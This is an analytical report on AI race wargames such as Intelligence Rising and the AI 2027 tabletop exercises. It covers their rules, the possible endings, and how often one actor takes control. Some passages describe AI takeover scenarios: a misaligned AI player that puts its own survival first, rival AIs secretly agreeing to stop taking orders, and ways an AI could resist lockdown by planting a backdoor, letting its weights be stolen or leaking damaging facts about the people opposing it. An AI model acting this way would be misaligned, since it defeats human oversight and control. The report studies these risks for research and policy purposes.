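# Why AI race wargames end with one actor in control, and how often they do

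## What AI race wargames are and what counts as one actor taking over

An AI race wargame simulates the competition to build very powerful artificial intelligence. Players act as governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself, and decide each turn what those actors do as the technology improves. Researchers have run these games since 2017, mostly for officials, company staff and students. In many accounts, the game ends with one side, or an AI system, in lasting control of everyone else. Some of the players will go on to make real decisions about AI, so it matters whether that ending is common and why it happens.

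A wargame is any simulation, with or without combat, in which players make decisions in assigned roles and those decisions affect what happens next. According to RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, the basic features of a game include several independent decision makers and results that have no direct effect on the real world. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that people play by discussion around a table over a few hours, usually with one or two facilitators, who run the game, narrate events and usually decide what the players' actions achieve. Most AI race games with human players take this form.

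### How a game runs

Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these games, typically has four teams. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes some teams playing governments, such as China and the United States, and others playing technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier version for eight players: a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each of two companies, Google's parent Alphabet and Tencent.

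A turn covers one or two years of game time, and a game lasts four to eight turns. In each turn, the teams first negotiate over anything from shared data to a joint safety programme. They then choose private actions that only the facilitator sees, such as a secret research project or the theft of a rival's work, and public actions that everyone sees, such as a new regulation. The facilitator works out the results and reads a "world update" to everyone at the start of the next turn, but gives secret results only to the team concerned.

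Adjudication means deciding what an action achieves, whether by a written rule, dice or the facilitator's judgement. In the eight-player game, research runs mostly on rules and dice. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent", which it uses either to research new technologies or to build products and capabilities from the technologies it already has. The technologies form a tree, so a team must finish the earlier ones before it can start the later ones. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, so more talent improves the odds, though a small team can still succeed. When players proposed actions that no rule covered, such as founding new organisations, the facilitator had to judge the outcome. In the earlier free-form games the facilitator judged nearly everything, and Avin and colleagues concede that results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how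 the world works.

Players try to bring about the world their character would want. The designers of the free-form games asked players to be realistic but not timid, and suggested that one in ten of their actions be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. A well-calibrated imitation of a real actor would include such unlikely actions at roughly that rate.

Games can end in different ways. A session may run out of turns, and some versions have victory conditions, stated results that count as winning for a team. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the free-form version of the game typically continued until a team reached radically transformative AI (RTAI), and the designers added victory conditions later. RTAI is the most advanced level of AI in the game, with effects comparable to those of the agricultural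 or industrial revolution. After play, the facilitator holds a debrief to reveal the hidden moves, and the players judge how well each role did by its own goals.

A game can therefore end without a winner. In one free-form game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a basic income that kept the population mostly content, and a Chinese city about to open on Mars. Somebody had reportedly built artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. It is open to interpretation whether anyone controlled anyone else by then.

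### From Prussian staff games to the AI race

Avin and colleagues trace the serious wargame to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, where two teams fought over a territory on a board so that officers could learn strategy without casualties. The British army adopted wargames in the late 1800s. Between the two world wars, the US Naval War College played long series of them. Advocates of gaming still credit those games with shaping the tactics of the Pacific war.

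Nuclear weapons shifted the focus of wargaming away from troop movements. In the 1950s RAND ran political-military games in which players faced a political crisis as much as a battle. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) is about these games. By 1961 the work was well enough known for the folk singer Malvina Reynolds to mock it in "The RAND Hymn". Some early enthusiasts hoped gaming would become a rigorous science. A later RAND paper, *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (Schwabe, 1994), left open whether it had, and made the more modest claim that a good game increases understanding.

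The AI games began in 2017, when Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. CSER says it "did not end well". He and others then ran more than 30 free-form events with between 3 and 70 participants. From about 2019 they fixed the roles, resources and research rules, partly to make sessions more alike and partly so that less expert facilitators could run them. This version became Intelligence Rising, and a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has been responsible for it since 2022. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 of its games.

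A second family of games comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. Its *About Us* page invites outside groups to run the accompanying tabletop exercise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one of these exercises, and his account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes 30-minute rounds that each stand for a few months. When a person plays the AI, that player can choose to take over. Avin and colleagues list no AI system among the roles in their games, so an AI could turn on its makers there only if the facilitator announced it.

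### Seven endings

"One actor takes over" can describe several quite different results. From here on, a "single-winner outcome" means an ending in which one actor (a state, a company, a small group or an AI system) holds lasting control that no other actor can contest.

| Ending | Who holds control | Single winner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state dominates | One government, over all other states and over its own companies | Yes |
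| A company or small group dominates | A firm, its leaders or a faction, over its own government too | Yes |
| AI takeover by one system | The AI, and not the people who built it | Yes |
| A bargain among AIs | Several AI systems from rival developers, on terms they agree among themselves | Yes, if they act together |
| Multipolar outcome | Two or more actors with comparable advanced AI, none controlling the rest | No |
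| Negotiated pause | Governments and companies that have agreed to stop or slow down | No |
| War without a winner | Nobody | No |

The line between state and company is easy to blur. If an American lab builds the decisive system and the US government then seizes the lab, the government has won. But the government has lost, along with everyone else, if the lab's leaders use the system to put themselves beyond government control. Recording both games as "the US won" would hide the main difference between them, which is who took control.

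AI takeover is harder to spot because it looks exactly like victory for the developer until the AI stops doing what the developer's team wants. Until then, the team with the best AI is ahead on every measure, so a record of which team got there first would list it as the winner even though it lost. The bargain among AIs affects two teams in a similar way. Suppose the American and Chinese systems secretly agree to share the future between them and stop taking orders. For the human players this is a takeover, and it counts as one here as long as the systems act together. If the systems remained rivals, each with its own forces, the world would be multipolar with no human government among the powers.

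The outcomes in the last three rows differ in how long they might last. A multipolar outcome may hold for decades even if it is tense. A negotiated pause lasts only while no party breaks the agreement, secretly or openly, and a party that breaks it successfully could turn the pause into one of the first four endings. War belongs in the last row only when it leaves nobody in control, because a war with a clear victor is a single-winner outcome reached by force.

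### What a single winner needs

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. A government could hold such an advantage and decline to use it. Being first to build a powerful system is a still weaker position, and it leads to lasting control only if the lead grows, the leader has a way to turn that lead into control, and rivals do not stop the leader in time.

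The lead is how much earlier one developer reaches a given AI capability than the next developer does. If the leader and the runner-up (the actor or bloc closest behind) advance at the same steady pace, a one-year lead stays at one year. Research feedback, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could make the lead grow because the leader gets the faster research first. Theft of the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could wipe out most of a year's lead. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, given enough compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs).

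An actor with superior AI must take some further step to gain control. It might disable rivals' weapons by cyberattack, build new weapons, or grow so rich that others depend on it. Whichever route it takes, it has to deal with some rivals' nuclear weapons, which superior AI does not by itself disable. No historical case shows whether any of these plans would succeed, so the facilitator of a tabletop exercise has to decide.

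Rivals must notice the danger, agree that it is a danger, and have some way to act on it, such as sabotage, a military strike, a treaty or pooling resources. Secrecy and long turns both shorten the time they have to respond. If a team advances in private during a two-year turn and the others first hear of it in the next world update, their response comes up to two years late, even if they would have acted sooner.

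If any one of the three conditions fails, no single actor wins. If each had a one-in-two chance and they were independent, all three would hold one time in eight. They are surely not independent, since a fast-growing lead makes conversion easier and leaves rivals less time, so the figure could be much higher in a model with strong research feedback. It could also be higher with no feedback at all if the facilitator is generous.

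### Teaching, exploring and testing

How strongly a game's ending counts as evidence depends on the game's purpose. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) distinguish three uses. Teaching games make ideas vivid, exploratory games show which considerations and decisions come up in a situation nobody has faced, and analytical games test a specific hypothesis. To test a hypothesis, researchers must run the game repeatedly in two versions that differ in one respect, and assign players to the versions at random. Goldblum and Reddie did this with SIGNAL, a nuclear crisis game, by changing which weapons players had, and found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

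In an essay on military education, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, divides games more finely, into four kinds. The first is a ten-minute mini-game that teaches one concept, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The second is an open role-play in which players learn from each other. The third is a structured game that shows how a system works, and the fourth is a long series of games, varied over years, that produces new ideas. The free-form AI games match her open role-play, and the later rules moved Intelligence Rising towards the structured kind. Bartels warns that open role-play may strongly reinforce lessons that are wrong.

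The AI games lean towards teaching. CSER lists making RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible" as the first purpose of Intelligence Rising, ahead of passing on lessons from research and studying how players think. Avin and colleagues deliberately compressed the timeline of their games, partly to make the setting more engaging and dramatic, and say they point out this bias in every debrief. Their players also often knew little about what a technology executive or the head of an AI lab would do. These are not faults in a teaching exercise, but if designers pick a setting because it makes dramatic change likely, the number of sessions that end dramatically is weak evidence of how likely such change is in the real world. Counting winners is also a problem in the free-form version, because it typically stopped when RTAI arrived, just as the second and third conditions for a single winner would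 start to matter.

Role-play can still provide real information about how people behave in a conflict. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people forecast the decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did terribly when they only imagined themselves in the other party's position, and groups that acted out the roles against each other did much better. But those conflicts depended on human decisions, while an AI race also depends on how fast the technology moves and what it can do, which players cannot discover by role-playing.

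Finding out how often AI race games end with a single winner requires counting each type of ending separately. It is harder to tell whether the incentives of a race or the rules of the game produced that outcome. Even a simple finding can have either explanation. Avin and colleagues report that in almost all of their games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Competitors may behave this way when none of them can risk stopping. But the rules may also explain it, because players in the structured version held a stock of AI talent that the research rules let them use only for new AI technologies and new AI products.

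## Intelligence Rising: 43 facilitated games and how they ended

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Several teams often reached RTAI together on the last turn, which would be unexpected if AI races naturally left one winner. But the study has no tally of endings. It relies on three facilitators' memories and describes frequencies in phrases such as "quite a few games" and "a large minority", so readers can't calculate what share of the games ended with one actor in control.

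### Who played, and who kept the record

Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three had helped design the game. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each session, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states, and they did so for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not facilitated, gave each of the others the forms from their own games and asked them to answer three questions separately. He then led a session in which they sorted their answers into groups, including twelve for recurring behaviour. A claim that something happened "often" therefore means that the three facilitators, who had swapped experiences for years, agreed that they had seen it often.

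In 38 of the games, the players came from an existing group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six student groups and four AI companies among these groups, and have no category for governments. The other five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so most of those playing the Chinese leadership were Westerners. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, but doubted that more confident portrayals would be more accurate.

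### One turn, step by step

The 43 games used a version that the designers adapted for online play during the pandemic, though many groups later played it in person. The four teams are still the American and Chinese governments, an American company (now Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese company (now Tencent or Baidu). The designers had tried other actors in the early free-form games, but teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern the companies building it tended to have little effect on the outcome.

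Each team has a score for hard power (mainly its military), soft power (its influence over opinion, talent and laws), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI talent, which in this version stands for researchers, data and compute together.

After negotiating, each team chooses its policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. A team gets only two per turn, and at least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players. The US government might, for example, announce a safety law and hack Tencent in secret. Each team must also assign all its talent every turn, publicly or in secret, and can put its researchers on safety technologies. No team knows what the others have chosen that turn until the facilitator resolves everything at once.

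The facilitator resolves an action by rolling six-sided dice, and each five or six is a success. An action that needs only one success has a 33% chance of succeeding with one die, 70% with three and 87% with five. A team that develops automated propaganda gains a point of soft power, and a team that completes the first general language model gains a point of talent, which is a simple form of research feedback.

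The technology tree now has two lanes, one for language and models of the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, players can reach two kinds of RTAI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work without forming one agent. New AI products create "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, and global stability falls if nobody deals with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

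A team wins by developing either kind of RTAI safely, or by holding one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or any team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures. Each team that deploys RTAI makes its own safety roll. Facilitators differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, so the odds on the game's most important roll could depend on who was facilitating.

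### Winners take all

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the usual ending as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Typically, one team makes the last basic breakthrough and publishes it, or the facilitator announces that somebody else has discovered it independently. Several companies then put their talent into training and deploying RTAI on the same turn. Theft can have the same effect. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal what it had failed to discover. Sometimes nobody reacted in time, and both blocs rolled for safety.

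More winners mean a higher risk of disaster, because a single unsafe system is catastrophic for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the world survives 80% of the time with one system, 64% with two, and only 51% with three. The 80% is illustrative, but the risk rises with each added system for any figure below 100%. A race that ends in a tie could therefore be more dangerous than one with a clear winner, even though no actor dominates the others at deployment.

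The outcome after a failed roll is less clear, because the facilitators say only that the final narrative "does not go well". An unsafe AGI might seize control, which would make the AI the single winner, or it might wreck the world and leave nobody in charge. The study does not separate these cases or give the number of failed rolls, so a game with several successful developers could still count as an AI takeover.

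The length of the turns also makes ties more likely, because the facilitator resolves all the research in a two-year round together. If Alphabet would have finished in the first month and Tencent in the twentieth, both would reach RTAI on the same turn. A 19-month lead might be enough to dominate the world if research feedback were strong, but the game can't represent it. Play also stops at about this point, before one of the successful systems could pull ahead. The finding is decent evidence that players struggle to keep a breakthrough to themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether a world with several RTAI systems would remain multipolar.

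Some games did have a single winner. Cyber power was often decisive late in play, and occasionally a team gained such a large advantage that the game ended before anyone had built RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this was "not frequent". They also discuss games in which China or the United States won the race and its system spread that country's values, but they give no count for either outcome. In the cyber cases, the rules set the superiority a leader needed at three points for one turn, although how much a leader would need is one of the hardest questions about AI races.

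### How teams treated each other

The facilitators list recurring behaviours along with the rules behind each one. The table below shows the behaviours most relevant to whether one actor ends up in control.

| What recurred | How often | Rules that made it possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games | Cyber power; secret actions |
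| Deception, with public good behaviour and private cheating | Most games | Secret actions |
| A race between companies | Almost always, when all research was public | Talent and research progress |
| Companies leaving safety until the very end | A recurring pattern, with no frequency given | Victory conditions; safety roll |
| National blocs of government and company | A recurring pattern, with no frequency given | Choice of teams |
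| An attack by the runner-up on the leader | Quite a few games | Victory conditions; hard, soft and cyber power |
| Breaking an agreement to slow down or build RTAI jointly | Common in the few games that had one | Optional defection check |

Theft shortens the leader's lead, which makes a single winner less likely, but it also starts conflicts. Players often learned in the last turns that a rival had copied the work they had spent the whole game on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now consider such a theft one of the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in a race. Pooling cyber power for defence helped, though an attacker could still succeed with a lucky roll. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up armies. They suggest one reason is that teams can build cyber power in secret, while military power grows in public.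 This is plausible in the real world too, but in the game the secrecy comes from the rules.

The deception was often simple. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, but secretly continues to advance them. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies. Players rarely prioritized rigorous audits, though these are the obvious remedy.

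The blocs formed without instruction. The players for China and its technology company usually sat at the same table and planned together, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. The American government had to spend its early turns persuading its companies to join forces. This difference comes partly from how the facilitators judged attempts at nationalisation. A US government that tried to take over a company had to pass extra checks, such as for opposition in Congress and legal challenges. Complete nationalisation was easier for China, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this a large part of why China coordinated better and often had more success in working towards safe RTAI. They may well be right about the two political systems, but the games cannot confirm it because the facilitators built that difference into the odds.

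In most games, states raced through companies that they funded or supported. In a large minority the states raced directly, which often required nationalisation. The trailing bloc had a strong motive to attack, because a government with no guarantee of keeping its independence could see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators saw players treat this as a justification for military or cyber attacks. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry.

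The victory conditions make such an attack less risky than it would be in reality. A team that expects to lose on the next turn has little to lose by attacking, since the game will end before the consequences matter. A real government about to lose an AI race might attack anyway, but it would have to weigh the risk that a nuclear-armed opponent would destroy its cities.

Players also slowed rivals by attacking the supply of chips. In around a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of compute and took control of the chipmaker TSMC's factories. This set American companies back significantly but generally did not decide the game, because it slowed AI progress without stopping it.

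Treaties to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. The game's procedure may partly explain this. After the teams reached an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply or try to defect, and said how easy defection would be, given the effort the teams had put into verification. This fairly represents a real temptation, but it also prompts every player to consider cheating when they might otherwise have moved on.

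No team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, so ignorance cannot explain this. The way the game ends may explain more. A team that holds back on the final turn gives up its victory, and it still loses if another team deploys an unsafe system. Holding back removes only one of the dangerous rolls. Unfinished safety work also carries no penalty until the single safety check at deployment, so companies have a reason to work on capabilities first and rush through the missing safety technologies at the end.

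### A game that China won

One online game, which Gruetzemacher facilitated for five players, did end with a single state in control. Two players shared the US government, and the other three each played one of China, Tencent and Alphabet.

The player for China had played before. China started with five points of cyber power to the United States' four, and in the first round the player decided to extend this lead in secret until it reached three points, enough to win. The dice rolls went against China for two rounds, but the investment kept producing returns.

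The US team meanwhile spent six years of game time on an international agreement to stop most research into more capable AI and concentrate on safety. All the major actors eventually accepted it, but it had no arbiter, and companies without a player, including OpenAI and Sony, could continue their research. The first draft contained a ban on hacking that would have reduced China's cyber power by one point. The player for China left the ban out of the next draft, and the American player, under time pressure, signed without noticing.

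Then China came close to winning through cyber power. The US team agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons, which would have blocked China's victory. Alphabet instead used the opportunity to pursue AGI. Its player reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so it should be the one to build AGI if anyone did. The player wanted to do this secretly but did not really understand how secret actions worked, so did it openly. The US government could not stop Alphabet because it had already used both its actions that turn. One of its players spent the remaining two minutes in despair and only later thought of sending the army into the company.

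China responded with a large cyber operation and a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters in California. The US team offered to submit to Chinese rule, but the offer failed on a dice roll, so the team defended Alphabet while the company, with only one point of talent left, rolled for AGI and failed. A newly elected American president then attacked China with nuclear weapons, but China's coalition had spread its cyber forces widely enough to survive. With a decisive strategic advantage, China chose comprehensive AI services over AGI, spent years checking the safety procedures and passed its safety roll. It used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

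Of the seven endings, this is the one in which a state dominates. Research feedback contributed little to the outcome. The team closest to RTAI lost, and the winner used its superior cyber power to gain lasting control and built RTAI only afterwards. Competition clearly drove some of the decisions, since the Americans feared a Chinese victory and Alphabet feared that a less careful company would reach RTAI first.

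But the rules strongly influenced the outcome. The Americans broke their own agreement because China's cyber lead was about to win it the game at the end of a round, and a real cyber lead has no such deadline. The US government couldn't stop Alphabet's AGI research once it came to light because of the limit of two actions per turn. The facilitator's view mattered too. Before the attack, Gruetzemacher told the player for China in a private call that other countries would condone the use of military power. Afterwards, he thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept its AGI project secret, and that dice should have decided whether it did.

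The player for China also had a personal motive. This player expected the others, who came from an AI safety programme, to be kind and cooperative, and asked for the role in order to outmanoeuvre them and teach them a lesson about ruthless partners. The agreement might have lasted if someone else had played China.

China's years of safety checks look like an exception to the rule that no team delays. China probably took that time because it had already beaten its rivals and had nothing to lose by waiting. If so, teams rush because somebody else might deploy first, not because they take the danger lightly.

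### What improved the endings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games went better when states coordinated by sharing research, working jointly on safety or agreeing on regulation. Pauses also helped if they came before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services and left time to verify safety. This is consistent with the finding that nobody delayed deployment, since pausing development several turns from the end is a much smaller sacrifice for a team than holding back a finished system on the last turn. The facilitators considered such caution perhaps less realistic than the rest of the game.

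Teams that negotiated only when RTAI was close usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept, and often broke the hasty agreements they did reach. Teams had the best chances when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues had also found that agreements were easier when cooperation started early or when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. In almost every later game, at least one team championed AI safety. That often helped, though the facilitators suspect that some of these teams were after soft power. Even a treaty that everyone kept did not guarantee a good ending, because the teams typically still had to roll for the safety of the final system.

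American elections made long-term agreements harder. The facilitator held one every second turn, or every four years of game time, and decided it by a dice roll adjusted for conditions such as unemployment or foreign interference. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, players often abandoned the previous strategy and other states lost trust in American promises. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The facilitators describe China's government as typically the more responsible and predictable one. Some of that predictability surely comes from the rules, since only the American team faced elections.

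The facilitators came to believe that if only one RTAI system becomes dominant, an agreement on what happens to the losers is critical to a good ending. If each side promises in advance to let the other keep its autonomy and form of government, the runner-up has less reason to attack. Over the years, the three facilitators, who live in the United Kingdom and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially one with such a guarantee, because they consider it far better than a global catastrophe. A leader who honored the guarantee would have a decisive strategic advantage but decline to use it.

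The promise seems hard to enforce. If China agreed to let Western states develop their own RTAI and then developed it first, nobody could compel it to honour the agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that developers would have to build the commitment into the AI systems themselves, and that each side would need to inspect the other's most sensitive national project to check that it had done so, a level of cooperation they call unprecedented. They also point to Taiwan and to Russia's territorial ambitions as cases where a state may refuse to promise its neighbours autonomy at all. Still, the proposal addresses the reason players gave for attacking, which a treaty about safety alone does not.

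### What the designers built in

Some of the recurring story comes from decisions the designers made before anyone played. They kept the compressed timeline of the earlier games, in which AI progresses faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. A quick race also kept the political setting familiar. By 2024 the designers thought the accelerated schedule had proved surprisingly accurate, so it may no longer distort the early levels of the tree. But the pace still ensures that RTAI is within reach in one afternoon. When they wrote, nobody had reached the last level in reality, and the schedule's accuracy for the early levels is weak evidence of how fast the last ones will follow.

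Slow government is another built-in feature. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create new problems unless governments regulated or invested in foresight early. In most games, companies outpaced governments, whose players often reacted to outdated concerns while companies were working on RTAI. This pattern was the game's default, but players could have broken it, so it is informative that they usually did not.

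The facilitators describe the game as zero-sum, though a footnote adds that it is "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly". The rules do allow everyone to lose together, and several teams can build safe RTAI. But only one team can hold a three-point lead in any given score, so a team that wants to win this way must stop its rivals from catching up, even when their growth does it no harm. CSER likewise describes the teams' objectives as conflicting. One of the American players in the game that China won complained that the set-up had no way for all parties to win, and said that the early effort to cooperate came from a personal liking for cooperation, not from any incentive in the game. Replaying the game with a shared victory condition could show how many of the attacks and broken treaties would disappear.

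Players did not always go along with the designers. They often objected to the scenario in which a single company becomes rich enough to "capture the future", although the rules allow something close to it, since a three-point lead in budget wins the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the players may have understood markets well, but they also suspect a failure of imagination and cite the East India Company as a precedent. That precedent only partly supports their view, because the British state eventually took over the company's rule in India. In either case, players who don't believe a company could dominate will rarely play towards that outcome, and the low number of such endings would then reflect their expectations.

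The limited set of actors could bias the results in the other direction. The game concentrates on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small start-ups were developing many of the most innovative AI products by 2024. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, and the designers found it hard to model companies that release their models openly. If more developers were close to the lead and more of the technology were public, a single winner would presumably be even rarer, and more systems could fail a safety roll.

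Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the games, ran them and interpreted them, and they write that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are also similar in age, gender and academic background. They would like other teams to develop and run role-plays about the future of AI, with different players in other parts of the world, and to compare the lessons.

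## The AI 2027 tabletop exercises: games in which the AI is a player

In Intelligence Rising, an AI could seize control only after a failed safety roll, and the facilitator then had to narrate what it did. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, one player plays the AI, alongside others who play the US president and the heads of the AI companies. The AI player has goals that the others may not know and can work against them for the whole session.

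### How the exercise works

The exercise developed alongside AI 2027, the scenario that the group published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, each with a single winner. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes these endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The group drew on more than a dozen early exercises when it wrote the scenario, and later exercises start from the scenario, so a game that ends the way AI 2027 does adds little independent support for it.

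Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, China has stolen the model weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The group starts here because it considers later parts of its forecast much less reliable. It expects governments to leave the companies mostly alone until about this point and to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. However, the starting scenario settles some of the most contested steps in an AI race, so players don't decide whether to race or roll dice to see whether the weights are stolen.

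A session has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours, though one player remembers more than six. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. Adler's game had about a dozen players, including one who played the US president, one who played the president's chief of staff and one who represented the entire AI safety community. Each round takes half an hour and covers a few months, so a four-hour session has at most eight rounds, or roughly two years of game time.

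In the AI 2027 exercises, AI capability rises at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts, and the players decide how to respond. In Intelligence Rising, teams had to put talent into each technology and roll for it. Players in the AI 2027 exercises can interrupt the schedule with a pause or a missile strike. Otherwise, superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything) arrives about nine months after the scenario starts. Most runs end with somebody developing it. This is some evidence that players find it hard to stop, but the default schedule would produce the same ending if the players did nothing.

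Chance determines the AI's goals, because the designers believe that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. Adler began by rolling dice for his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but had to put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In another game, the AI player drew from a distribution that contained aligned goals (those the developers intended), misaligned goals (those they did not) and mixtures of the two.

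The number of AI takeovers therefore depends partly on odds that the designers choose. As a hypothetical example, suppose that misaligned AIs take over in 80% of the games in which they appear and aligned AIs never do. If the dice make half of all AIs misaligned, 40% of games end in takeover. If the dice make only a fifth of them misaligned, the figure drops to 16%, even though everyone plays the same way. Anyone counting takeovers would need to know these odds first.

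Adler also pointed out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one could probably think of better plans than any of his. There is some evidence that human players make the AI less capable than it would be. One reader of AI 2027 asked why the scenario's misaligned AI, which handles its company's cybersecurity, lets the humans lock it down without resisting. It could have planted a way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked damaging facts about the people in the company who opposed it. One of the organisers called this the best objection they had received so far, and admitted that none of these things had happened in their games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

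The facilitator can also push the result the other way. Since nobody can spell out a superintelligence's plan, a facilitator may credit the AI with a success that no player has described. One participant wished for a game that responded faithfully to creative strategies rather than depending on quick ad hoc calls. A member of the AI 2027 team guided Adler's game. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He may be right, but a facilitator who shares his view will probably find an AI's success easier to believe.

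### No tally of endings

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times but describes the endings only in words, without counts. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. Sometimes the governments fail to react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others.

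The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a written scenario in which months of geopolitical upheaval lead to a grand treaty. In a comment on it, Kokotajlo finds that sequence a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because things like it happen "quite often" in the exercises.

Nobody appears to have published a count of outcomes, so the rate at which these games end with a single winner is unknown. Descriptions of the games show that the same starting position has led to company dominance, misaligned AI and war. If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, treaties are also fairly common, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw few treaties, most of which were broken. The difference is surprising because players of the AI 2027 exercise have far less time to negotiate. It may arise because the AI player's visible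 misbehaviour gives both governments a common enemy.

### A pause led by America and a pause proposed by China

One participant has described two games that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. In the US-led game, the American executive was much more afraid of losing control, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

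The easy win began with a government that the organisers consider unlikely. The premise resembled *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

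In "Optimal China", the China-led game, the Chinese leadership was the competent one, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes this to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose either way. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that left it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the US-led game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the China-led game, China had to offer the United States something better than an American victory, and it could not. Even if China were ahead on safety and put every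 resource into catching up on compute, it would still lack bargaining power if the American government and the leading lab did not care about takeover.

Suppose American leaders believe that racing gives them an 80% chance of controlling the future and a 20% chance of losing everything to a misaligned AI. A deal that guarantees them half the future is then worth less to them than racing (0.5 against 0.8). China would accept even a tenth, because it expects nothing if it loses. But if the Americans thought the AI had a 60% chance of winning, racing would be worth only 0.4, and they would want the deal whoever proposed it. The figures are made up and treat half the future as exactly half as good as all of it, but the example suggests that the leading country's fear of AI matters at least as much as who proposes the deal.

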